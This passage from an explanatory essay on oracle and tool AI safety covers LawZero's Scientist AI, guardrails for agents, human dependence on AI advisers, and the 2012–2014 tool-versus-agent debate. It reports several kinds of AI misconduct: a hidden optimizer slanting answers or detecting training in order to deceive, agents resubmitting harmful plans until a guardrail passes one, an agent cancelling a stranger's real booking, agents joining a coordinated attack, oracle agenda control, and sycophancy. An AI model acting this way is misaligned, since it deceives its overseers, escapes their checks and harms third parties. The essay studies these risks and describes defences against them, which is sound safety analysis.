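
Training might also produce a network that contains an optimizer (a process that pursues some goal), even though nobody rewarded that goal. The network could then predict accurately almost all the time and slant only the few answers that affected that goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound applies whatever the cause of the bad answers. To do serious harm, the hidden optimizer would have to slant many of the guardrail's estimates in a coordinated way, and few Predictors do this. They add that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which limits it as a reset would. The Explainer is also supposed to state the reasons for an answer in words, so that people can check them for signs of a plan.

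The argument from rarity seems weakest against a hidden optimizer, which could produce thousands of coordinated errors from one cause, much like the single misconception about chatbots. A low loss may not rule out such an optimizer either. If questions about harm make up 1% of training questions and the optimizer slants one in 10,000 of those, it affects one training question in a million, which would hardly change the average loss.

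The Explainer's reasons help only if they reflect what the network computes, and Bengio and colleagues concede that they have only partly solved the problem of learning what a model knows. LawZero nevertheless says that this kind of training "does not produce a schemer". The paper supports the weaker claim that, under its assumptions, the training is unlikely to produce one.

### Predicting what other AIs would write

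*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) raises another problem. A model that predicts human text may end up predicting what other AIs would write. Suppose a user asks a language model for the text of a paper on bank safety from 2040. If AI systems write most papers by then, the most accurate prediction is a paper by an AI. If that AI would hide a flaw in its advice, an accurate prediction includes the flaw.

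Contextualization partly solves this. A user of Scientist AI would ask whether a certain rule makes bank runs less likely, and the Predictor would give the probability that the statement is true. It would not need to predict what some future author would have answered. The data would include text by AI systems as communication acts, with the AI named as the source.

However, the Predictor can still predict text if asked. Bengio and colleagues want it to keep all of a language model's knowledge, and describe how to recover next-word probabilities from it by asking about statements of the form "the text continues with this word". Doing this repeatedly would recreate a language model, along with the problem of AI authors. The Predictor's answers would still be honest, because they would accurately describe what an author would write, even if that author were dishonest.

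For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues would allow only factual questions and forbid questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Another copy of the system would filter out forbidden questions. It is unclear which questions this filter should block, because whether Harbour Bank fails depends on the behaviour of its depositors, who are also agents.

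### What LawZero has tested

The case for Scientist AI is still almost entirely theoretical. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, and they list what contextualization must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way and LawZero will evaluate each component at increasing scales.

LawZero's *Research* presents one experiment alongside the design papers, and it used existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching off some activations (dropout) or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence was affected. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used dropout during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might use it to detect that it is being trained.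 A hidden optimizer that detected this could give accurate answers in training and slanted ones later. The experiment doesn't show that any model does this.

Parts of the design could be tested fairly cheaply, well before anybody builds a large Predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving a system pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what somebody said, and checking whether its answers stay consistent when the questions are translated or paraphrased. Their full design starts from a random network, but they think that retraining an existing language model on contextualized data could provide early evidence. If such a model still gave popular falsehoods a high probability when asked about them as facts, that would be serious evidence against the idea.

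### A guardrail for agents

LawZero also wants to use the Predictor to check the actions of other AI systems. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before the agent can install it, the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, to interrupt an essential service and to create a new weakness. The surrounding code compares these estimates with fixed limits and allows the action, asks a person or switches to a safer alternative.

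They also describe a real case that such a check might have stopped. An Australian man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the list. It couldn't undo the cancellation. To prevent this, a guardrail would have needed to predict that the test would cancel a real booking, and its designers would have needed to include small harms to strangers in their definition of *H*.

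Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up. Suppose each action can raise the log-odds of a disaster by as much as 0.1, and these increases accumulate. After 100 actions, the odds could be about 22,000 (*e*<sup>10</sup>) times higher, so a one-in-a-million risk would become roughly 2%. Lu and Bengio describe how AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test began by leaving notes for each other in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of those notes might have seemed harmless if a guardrail had checked each one separately.

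An agent can also keep submitting harmful plans until one gets through. If a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an agent has a 0.1% chance of success with a single plan and a 63% chance of getting at least one through if it submits 1,000 different ones. This is partly why the guardrail has to be so capable. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says it must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. LawZero had $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers at that point, and he hoped a demonstration would persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for training at full scale.

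*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail program can correctly label every possible agent as safe or unsafe. The proof constructs an agent that runs the guardrail on itself, then does something unsafe if the label is "safe" and something harmless if the label is "unsafe". The label is wrong either way, but the second error is only a false alarm. A guardrail that blocks every agent it can't determine to be safe can therefore avoid passing an unsafe agent as safe, but it will also block some agents that would have done no harm.

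### Making the Predictor part of an agent

Bengio and colleagues also argue that the Predictor could supply the knowledge for a capable agent while keeping its own guarantees. The Scaffold would hold the goal, make plans and use tools such as web search, and the Predictor would estimate what each plan would lead to. Search results would go through contextualization before reaching the Predictor. If a trained component decided which tools to use, its developers could reward it only for making the predictions more accurate.

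The guarantees would still cover only the Predictor. A Scaffold whose goal is to make money can use an honest forecast that a plan will make money by ruining a competitor. Whether the plan goes ahead then depends on the guardrail and on what its designers counted as harm. Bengio and colleagues say that specifying harm well enough to withstand an optimizer would arguably solve the whole problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend, known as the alignment problem.

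A company that wanted a better agent would also be tempted to train the whole system on whether its plans succeeded. If that training changed the Predictor as well as the Scaffold, the Predictor would learn from the consequences of its own answers, and the argument for a small *C*<sub>bad</sub> would no longer apply.

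## How an adviser gains influence without acting

LawZero hopes that consequence-invariant training will keep a Predictor from developing preferences about what happens after it answers. But that training has no effect on the people who read the answers. Over the years, they may stop checking what a good adviser tells them, lose the skill to check it, and reorganise their work around its advice. An oracle could end up settling most decisions this way without ever taking an action or having a goal.

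### From good advice to dependence

Suppose the health ministry asks its oracle every week whether a particular hospital will run short of beds. With invented numbers, say the panel of doctors would get 80% of these questions right on its own, the oracle gets 95% right, and their mistakes are independent. The two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

- oracle right, doctors wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19
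- doctors right, oracle wrong: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

The oracle is therefore right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, or about 83%. Doctors who notice this will start to defer to it, and they will usually be correct to do so.

Doctors who always defer to the oracle get less practice at forecasting. If their accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the oracle is right in about 93% of disagreements. Deferring then makes even more sense, although the oracle hasn't improved. The doctors also correct none of its mistakes, and they would accept a slanted forecast as readily as an honest one.

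The ministry might then close its own forecasting office, let hospitals hire nurses according to the oracle's forecast, and write the forecast into contracts with suppliers. Each change would make the oracle harder to switch off, even though none gives it a new way to act.

Suppose the ministry suspects a slant that would cost it £20 million. In the first year, switching the oracle off costs £1 million, so doing it is worthwhile if the probability of a slant is above 5%. Ten years later the ministry has no forecasters left, and switching the oracle off costs £50 million. Keeping the oracle would then be cheaper even if everybody knew about the slant. Armstrong warned of this kind of dependence in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*.

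The oracle in this example needs no hidden motive. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that this kind of problem would remain even if AI systems did what their users intend. The solutions such a system prefers are always biased in some direction, and the more the system affects people's choices, the more that bias restricts what they do.

### Counting who can decide

A ministry worried about this needs a way to measure it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a RAND report, proposes using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a set of members who can get their way whatever the others do. It is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

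Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking three things: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten of these. If AI systems replace the human members one at a time, the ten coalitions change as follows:

| Humans | AIs | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
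|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Replacing the first human with an AI removes six of the ten ways humans could win a vote by themselves. With three humans and two AIs, the humans can win alone only if all three agree, and with two humans and three AIs they can't win alone at all. The smallest winning coalition has three members throughout, so someone who tracked only its size would see no change.

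The table treats the AI members as separate voters, which may understate their influence. If the two AIs in the third row are copies of one model and always vote together, they lose only when all three humans vote against them. If each human votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, that happens one time in eight.

Moon and Boudreaux call this second route to lost influence *AI enfranchisement*, meaning that AI systems gain decision-making power. The first route is *human disenfranchisement*, in which fewer people take part. For example, the ministry might cut a committee from five people to three and then to one. The third route is agenda control.

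Enfranchisement can apply even to an oracle, which has no vote of its own, because a committee member who always votes as the oracle recommends has in effect given it one. If three of five members do this, the oracle controls a majority, even though all five members are human. Enfranchisement metrics are easy to calculate from a voting rule, but applying them to a case like this requires finding out how the members actually decide.

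In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Taken literally, this describes a jury that must be unanimous, since its only minimal coalition is all twelve jurors. Whether the end state is worrying therefore depends on who is in the coalition. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from an end state controlled by AI. The first, that the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, is the only one that requires the AI to resist. The others are that people might no longer have the skills to use that power, and that removing the systems from so many institutions would be complicated and expensive.

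Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people who still know how to do the work. The health ministry could, for example, have its doctors forecast without the oracle for one month a year.

### Choosing the options

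*Agenda control* is influence gained by deciding which options reach the people who choose. Suppose three officials have money for one winter programme, and the oracle advises them on how to run the meeting. They rank the programmes like this:

| Official | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | wards | vaccines | home care |
| Ben | vaccines | home care | wards |
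| Chloe | home care | wards | vaccines |

Ana and Chloe prefer wards to vaccines, Ana and Ben prefer vaccines to home care, and Ben and Chloe prefer home care to wards. Each programme therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one. If the officials vote on two programmes first and then put the winner against the third, the order determines the result:

- Wards against vaccines first: wards win, then lose to home care.
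- Vaccines against home care first: vaccines win, then lose to wards.
- Home care against wards first: home care wins, then loses to vaccines.

Whichever programme the oracle keeps until last will win. The officials all vote honestly, and every minimal winning coalition consists of two humans, so a count of who voted would show nothing unusual.

The order affects the outcome only when preferences form a cycle. If Chloe preferred vaccines to wards, vaccines would beat both alternatives and win in any order. The oracle could still make home care win by leaving vaccines off the list. Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about options that the AI has excluded.

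Armstrong's low-bandwidth oracle has some protection against this, since Alice writes the list of permitted answers herself. Karnofsky's tool has much less, because it may consider a million plans and display five, and it has to leave out nearly all of them to be useful. A user can ask for other options but can't compare the five with everything the tool rejected. Boudreaux says that in his own work he writes down his ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

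### When accurate advice erodes shared knowledge

Dependence could also damage the knowledge a whole community relies on, as Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar argue in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), an economics working paper. They call the AI in their model "agentic", but it is a tool by Karnofsky's test, because it only gives recommendations, which people combine with what they already know.

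In the model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. A doctor needs general knowledge of medicine and specific knowledge of the patient, which is worthless without the general knowledge. Studying a case teaches her about that patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. That addition mostly helps other people, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to study. An AI that gives accurate advice about each patient makes studying less worthwhile, so she studies less. Her decisions this year may well improve, but she adds less to what all doctors know.

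General knowledge also goes out of date, for instance when new diseases appear. If *X* measures how precise it is, then in each period

1/*X*<sub>next</sub> = 1/(*X* + what people add) + *d*,

where *d* is the uncertainty created by changes in the world. Suppose *X* is 4, people add 1, and *d* is 0.05. Then 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, so *X* stays at 4. If AI advice halves what people add, *X* gradually falls to about 2.9. If people stop adding anything, it falls to 1 after 15 periods and continues towards zero.

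People also add less when *X* is low, because learning about a patient is less useful when general medicine is poor. A fall in general knowledge can therefore discourage the learning that would have restored it. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% drop in the reward cuts effort by about a third.

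Acemoglu and colleagues show that the critical elasticity is 4. When *X* is already close to zero, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people only halve their effort, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps falling. Above 4, a community can therefore suffer a "knowledge collapse" if its general knowledge drops below a tipping point. If the AI's advice is accurate enough, the tipping point disappears and the community collapses however much knowledge it started with. Below 4, more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge but doesn't cause this collapse.

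In both cases, under a technical condition on how much people initially know about their own situation, long-run welfare may rise at first as the AI becomes more accurate, but it eventually falls. The safety margin may be small. When effort is elastic enough for a collapse and the community is very large, the best level of accuracy under the paper's formulas is more than 80% of the level that causes complete collapse.

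MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a two-phase policy. Governments would first ban agentic AI temporarily, so that people could rebuild general knowledge above the tipping point, and then permanently cap its accuracy. Better ways to share what people learn, such as public forums and open repositories, would help in every version of the model without anyone deliberately making AI worse.

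Critics have attacked several of the model's assumptions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, although the main result depends on it. It also objects that the model doesn't let AI produce general knowledge, that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, and that the proposed remedy is politically infeasible. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address the objection about general knowledge in an extension where AI generates some by itself. In that version, general knowledge can still fall a long way, but never to zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats everyone in a generation as identical and that its generations don't overlap, so experienced people never teach younger ones.

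The most damaging of these objections seems to be that nobody has measured the elasticity. Without that measurement, the model shows how a collapse could happen but not whether medicine or any other field is close to one.

In a related model, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, studies an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds its summary back to them. In this model, if the system updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data improves what people learn across a wide range of conditions. Separate systems trained on local or specialised data improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes it worse on at least one subject.

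### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this kind of worry to whole societies and called the result *gradual disempowerment*. People currently have some control over the economy, culture and government partly because these systems depend on people to work, create and take part. If AI does those things better, people will lose their roles and, with them, much of their ability to keep the systems serving human values. This could happen without any single AI seizing power. The MTAIR project's map included a similar route to catastrophe.

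Most of this argument concerns AI that replaces people, but an earlier stage could involve AI that only advises them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI agents. Suppose a newspaper finds that reporters who let an assistant decide what is important write twice as many articles. It will hire more such reporters, even if the articles no longer reflect what any reporter thinks is important. This can happen without the assistant replacing any reporters or doing anything except giving advice.

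*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming, explicitly or implicitly, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. These accounts must also assume that people won't respond. A newspaper's readers might prefer articles with a reporter's own judgement in them, or a government might require human editors. Gradual change gives people more time to react than a sudden takeover would, although each step may seem too small to be worth reacting to.

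### How persuasive an adviser can be

People may follow advice because it is good or because the adviser is convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments measuring how convincing AI systems can be, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

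The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did. They also beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

Coaching didn't help the debaters much. After two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, they were 1.0 point more persuasive than before, a difference that could easily be chance. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages had a much larger effect. It normally wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words and made it wait roughly as long as a human would take to type them, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

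This is some evidence in favour of narrow answer channels, although the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as elite debaters with coaching. The restriction probably worked by reducing the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and their accuracy mattered little. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

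In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and people who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

When the researchers contacted people again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

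The results show what AI systems can do when instructed to persuade paid participants, so an oracle that just answers questions might influence people much less. But somebody who uses an adviser every day won't have a ten-month gap in which the effect can fade.

### Handing over judgement

Persuasion experiments can't show how often people hand over decisions of their own accord. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude. To avoid reading private messages, they used an automated tool to rate each conversation on whether it might leave the user with false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

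Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, which would be fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages 50 or 100 times in one conversation and apparently sent them with few changes. Others called the assistant "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

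These mostly measure potential harm, since a conversation rarely shows what the user did afterwards. A few users did come back and say they regretted sending a message the assistant had written, with comments like "it wasn't me".

Much of the concern is about *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. Some assistants endorsed users' elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to conversations in general. If developers train on those ratings, an incentive diagram would have a path from the answer through the user's opinion to the reward. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model (a program that predicts which answers people will prefer) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes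 chose the more disempowering answer.

The higher ratings could have a less worrying explanation. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may want to defer, and they don't count deference as harmful in itself. A tired parent who asks an assistant to plan the week's dinners hands over a decision but probably loses nothing that matters to them.

### Evidence on skill, and on change over time

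The evidence on whether advice weakens people's skills is mixed. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which people who used ChatGPT to help them write remembered their own arguments less well and produced texts that were more alike. They also cite Gerlich (2025), which found a loss of creativity among users of language models, especially younger ones. On a larger scale, activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell as people took their questions to AI systems instead. Wikipedia shows a similar pattern on subjects that ChatGPT covers well.

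Advice can also improve people's work. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) at a large firm, where an AI system helped customer service staff by giving them background on the problem they were handling. But in radiology, a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues found that experts often misinterpret AI recommendations. Accurate advice therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision, even before people have lost any skills.

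Some losses of skill don't matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if somebody needs it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it. The health ministry's doctors could safely forget how to draw a graph by hand, but they still need to be able to recognise a bad forecast.

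Most of these findings cover one session or a short period of AI use, whereas the argument about dependence concerns years. An early test can miss influence that builds up later, as in the model from *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for months, but only after the experiment's conversations had ended, and found that influence faded. To see whether it builds up, researchers would have to study people who keep going back to the AI.

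Sharma and colleagues come closest to such a measurement. In conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The rise followed the release of new Claude models, but the researchers don't know what caused it. Different people may have started to submit ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more. The study compared conversations from different times without following the same people, so it can't show whether anyone became more dependent.

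RAND suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, but this figure can mislead on its own. The ministry's doctors would override the oracle less often if it improved, but also if they stopped paying attention. The ministry could tell these apart by repeating its test with planted forecasts every year. If the doctors overrode fewer real forecasts but still caught the planted ones, the oracle would probably have improved. If they also began to miss the planted ones, they would have stopped checking or forgotten how.

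## Why tools are turned into agents

A ministry whose doctors no longer catch bad forecasts may well connect its oracle to the hospitals' booking software and let it open beds itself, without redesigning the oracle. People have argued since 2012 about whether very capable tools would stay tools, and whether the pressure to change them would come from the systems or from their owners.

### The exchange of 2012

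Karnofsky proposed a tool that scores the available actions and shows the user the best one. A month later, Yudkowsky (2012) argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that both steps hide most of the difficulty.

A planner can't score every possible action. Even a route planner takes shortcuts and may return a route that is only close to the best. Harder problems need much more than shortcuts. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, but it took researchers about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A tool that beat people at problems like this would have to do original research and write its own code. The plan it found would depend on its search method as well as on what the user wanted.

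Having the tool show its plan for people to check is no easier. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A user given a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer can't check that the protein will fold as claimed. The designers might therefore require plans that people can understand. The tool then has to choose between explanations by predicting what each will make the user believe, and somebody has to define a good result. If a good result is an accurate belief, the tool may select forecasts that make themselves true, like the forecast that caused the bank run. If it is a good outcome, the tool may give the user false information that leads to that outcome.

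Even a plain list of a plan's effects involves judgement. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a plan frees up computer storage by overwriting everybody's music. A tool that has no information about how much people value music might leave this effect out, and a tool that listed every change to every file would never finish.

Karnofsky tried to clarify his proposal using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. A program would compute the policy that AIXI would follow, print it in readable form, and answer questions about its effects. The developers would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then implement the policy by other means. Once they had done this often enough to trust the results, he wrote, "more automation may be called for".

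Yudkowsky answered that AIXI has no readable plan to print. It predicts only what its own sensors will receive, using programs that could represent the world in any way. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, yet its developers built a display that people understand. Yudkowsky then pointed out that the winning entry in Netflix's film-recommendation contest blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that people could easily tell why it recommended anything. Karnofsky guessed that its developers could, but neither of them checked.

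Both sides made concessions. Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might be the right design, and that a tool which didn't modify itself would spare its builders part of the work. He also admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what a person's approval adds to a plan. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, a representative of the Singularity Institute acknowledged that the institute had never answered the point about tools clearly in writing. Karnofsky granted that readable displays would be hard to build and that AGI might need different methods from ordinary software. He also accepted that some routes to AGI, such as copying a human brain, might not allow a tool at all.

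Holden Karnofsky had already considered that people might build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. In the part of his essay that a LessWrong user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he replied that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore the Singularity Institute's safety theory. He thought the sensible response was security that stops people from launching unsafe agents.

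Yudkowsky's technical points show that a safe tool needs much of the same design work as a safe agent, but they don't show that tools become agents. His evidence about ordinary software bears more directly on that question. Computers reallocate memory, cars apply stability control, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without waiting for a person's approval. Programs that do wait seem typical mainly because they are the ones people see. Karnofsky's own procedure also ends with more automation, so developers who follow it can turn a tool into an agent if the tool has a good record.

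### The best plan may include the tool

In 2014 Armstrong gave a reason why a tool might itself recommend the change, in a short post called *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose the health ministry asks a tool for the cheapest way to keep every hospital within its bed limit. Applied to this case, his argument runs as follows:

1. The tool searches for the plan that makes the best use of what the ministry controls, such as money, staff and influence.
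2. The ministry also controls the tool, which may be the most capable planner it has.
3. A plan in which the tool adjusts bookings every minute will probably beat one in which officials read a report every Monday.
4. The best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with the ministry's goal, and the more capable the tool is, the better this plan becomes.

Armstrong thinks the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. The plan needn't mention an agent openly. It might include a step that copies the tool's software into another system as a side effect, or one that gets officials to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which he counts as an indirect way of making the tool an agent.

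A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that the tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still describe an agent. The commenter also pointed out that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. That seems a fair reply for narrow tools. Google Maps searches over roads, so it can't suggest "connect me to the steering". Armstrong's argument applies only to tools that can consider almost any kind of plan, including plans about themselves.

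Despite the title, the argument doesn't require the tool to want anything. The plan ranks first because the ministry's own criterion includes money and beds but not the risk of handing over control. If the ministry gave that risk enough weight, the plan would rank lower. The ministry could also exclude any plan that gives software the power to act, but it would then face the old problem of defining the tool well enough to cover copies and near copies.

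In either case an official has to approve the plan. The argument shows how a tool's advice could give people another reason to build an agent, but not that the tool would become an agent if they refused. Armstrong adds that a tool with the wrong preferences might conceal this part of its plan. But such a tool would already have a goal of its own, which Karnofsky's definition rules out. Armstrong also says that working out how far his toy example applies to real systems would be a much longer project.

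Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small addition "seems like a good idea at the time". People could make these additions without the tool recommending them.

### Choosing what to compute and observe

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools at thinking as well as at getting things done, because thinking well involves many choices and a system that learns to make those choices has an advantage.

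Some of the choices happen inside a single calculation. A neural network can focus on the most informative part of a photograph and spend longer on difficult cases. Other choices happen during training. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will learn more from another cat than from another dog, so it benefits from picking its examples. Developers can also use one learning system to design another, and a system can choose experiments to run in the outside world.

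Choosing each test after seeing the last result can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a compound becomes toxic to cells above some concentration, and a laboratory has 1,024 candidates for the highest safe level. If it must fix its list of tests in advance, it needs 1,023 of them to be certain of finding the limit. If it can choose as it goes, it can test the middle of the remaining range each time and finish in ten. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind, along with the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it a tool in his sense, and then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

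He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can always choose to do nothing but communicate, which makes it a tool.

Gwern counts many more things as actions than Karnofsky does. When a network focuses on one corner of a photograph, nothing outside the computer changes, and the program can still finish by displaying an answer. AlphaGo's games against itself also took place inside a computer. The laboratory's ten tests do affect the world, but the tool could propose each one for a technician to approve, as Karnofsky suggested for data collection. Approving ten tests is little work compared with running a thousand.

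Approving each action becomes impractical when a system needs an enormous number of real attempts to learn. Gwern's example is a robot arm learning to grip. A collection of random movements would contain hardly any successful grips, so the robot has to try a movement, see what happens and try a better one. This is a good reason for developers to train capable systems by letting them act, at least in simulation. They could still deploy the finished system as an adviser, although a system trained by rewarding success may have acquired goals during training.

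The trivial proof is correct, but it compares only the best results. Extra options can make the worst available result much worse, even though they can't make the best one worse. A firm that cares about rare disasters could prefer the tool even if the agent performs better under ordinary conditions.

### When the reviewer is the slowest step

Gwern's commercial argument is that people would rather reach their destination without driving than get good advice about the route. Keeping a person in the process also limits its speed. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, even an infinitely fast algorithm can at most double the system's speed.

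The person may eventually add mistakes too. In "advanced chess", people play with help from computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves, but later players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

An example with invented numbers shows how human review limits the time an insurance firm can save with AI. A clerk takes 60 minutes to assess a claim and a supervisor takes 5 minutes to review it, for a total of 65 minutes. Replacing the clerk with an AI system that takes one minute cuts the total to 6 minutes. A faster version that takes 6 seconds cuts it only to 5.1 minutes, because nearly all the remaining time is review. Without review, a claim would take 6 seconds. The faster system can assess 600 claims an hour and a reviewer can check 12, so the firm needs 50 reviewers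 to keep up.

At £30 an hour, each review costs £2.50. If speed doesn't matter, the firm saves money by keeping the review when

AI's error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × cost of an error > £2.50.

| Situation | Error rate | Errors caught | Cost of an error to the firm | Saving per review | Worth £2.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI system | 2% | 75% | £400 | £6.00 | Yes |
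| More accurate system | 0.5% | 75% | £400 | £1.50 | No |
| First system, inattentive reviewers | 2% | 25% | £400 | £2.00 | No |
| More accurate system, firm pays customers' losses | 0.5% | 75% | £1,400 | £5.25 | Yes |

The firm drops the review in the second row even though the system still makes mistakes, because those mistakes now cost less than the reviewers. With the more accurate system, review saves money only when an error would cost more than about £670. The firm might let small claims through automatically and have people review only the large ones.

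The third row assumes that the reviewers have stopped paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Poor reviewing then becomes an argument for having no reviewers. Mitchell and her colleagues conclude instead that developers should give the needs of overseers at least as much weight as the capability of agents.

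In the last row, the law makes the firm pay the £1,000 that each error costs its customers, so the review is worth keeping again. In the earlier rows, the firm had no financial reason to count that loss.

Human review is less practical in industries where firms must act faster. An insurance customer can wait five minutes, and the insurer can hire more reviewers to work in parallel, but a trading firm would lose its opportunity before anyone could review the trade. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the reason for deploying an agent, which is that it works by itself.

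The firm turns its tool into an agent by deleting a step from its own procedure, and it doesn't need to change the AI system to do so. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop such changes, but he expects the pressure to remain.

### The case for keeping tools

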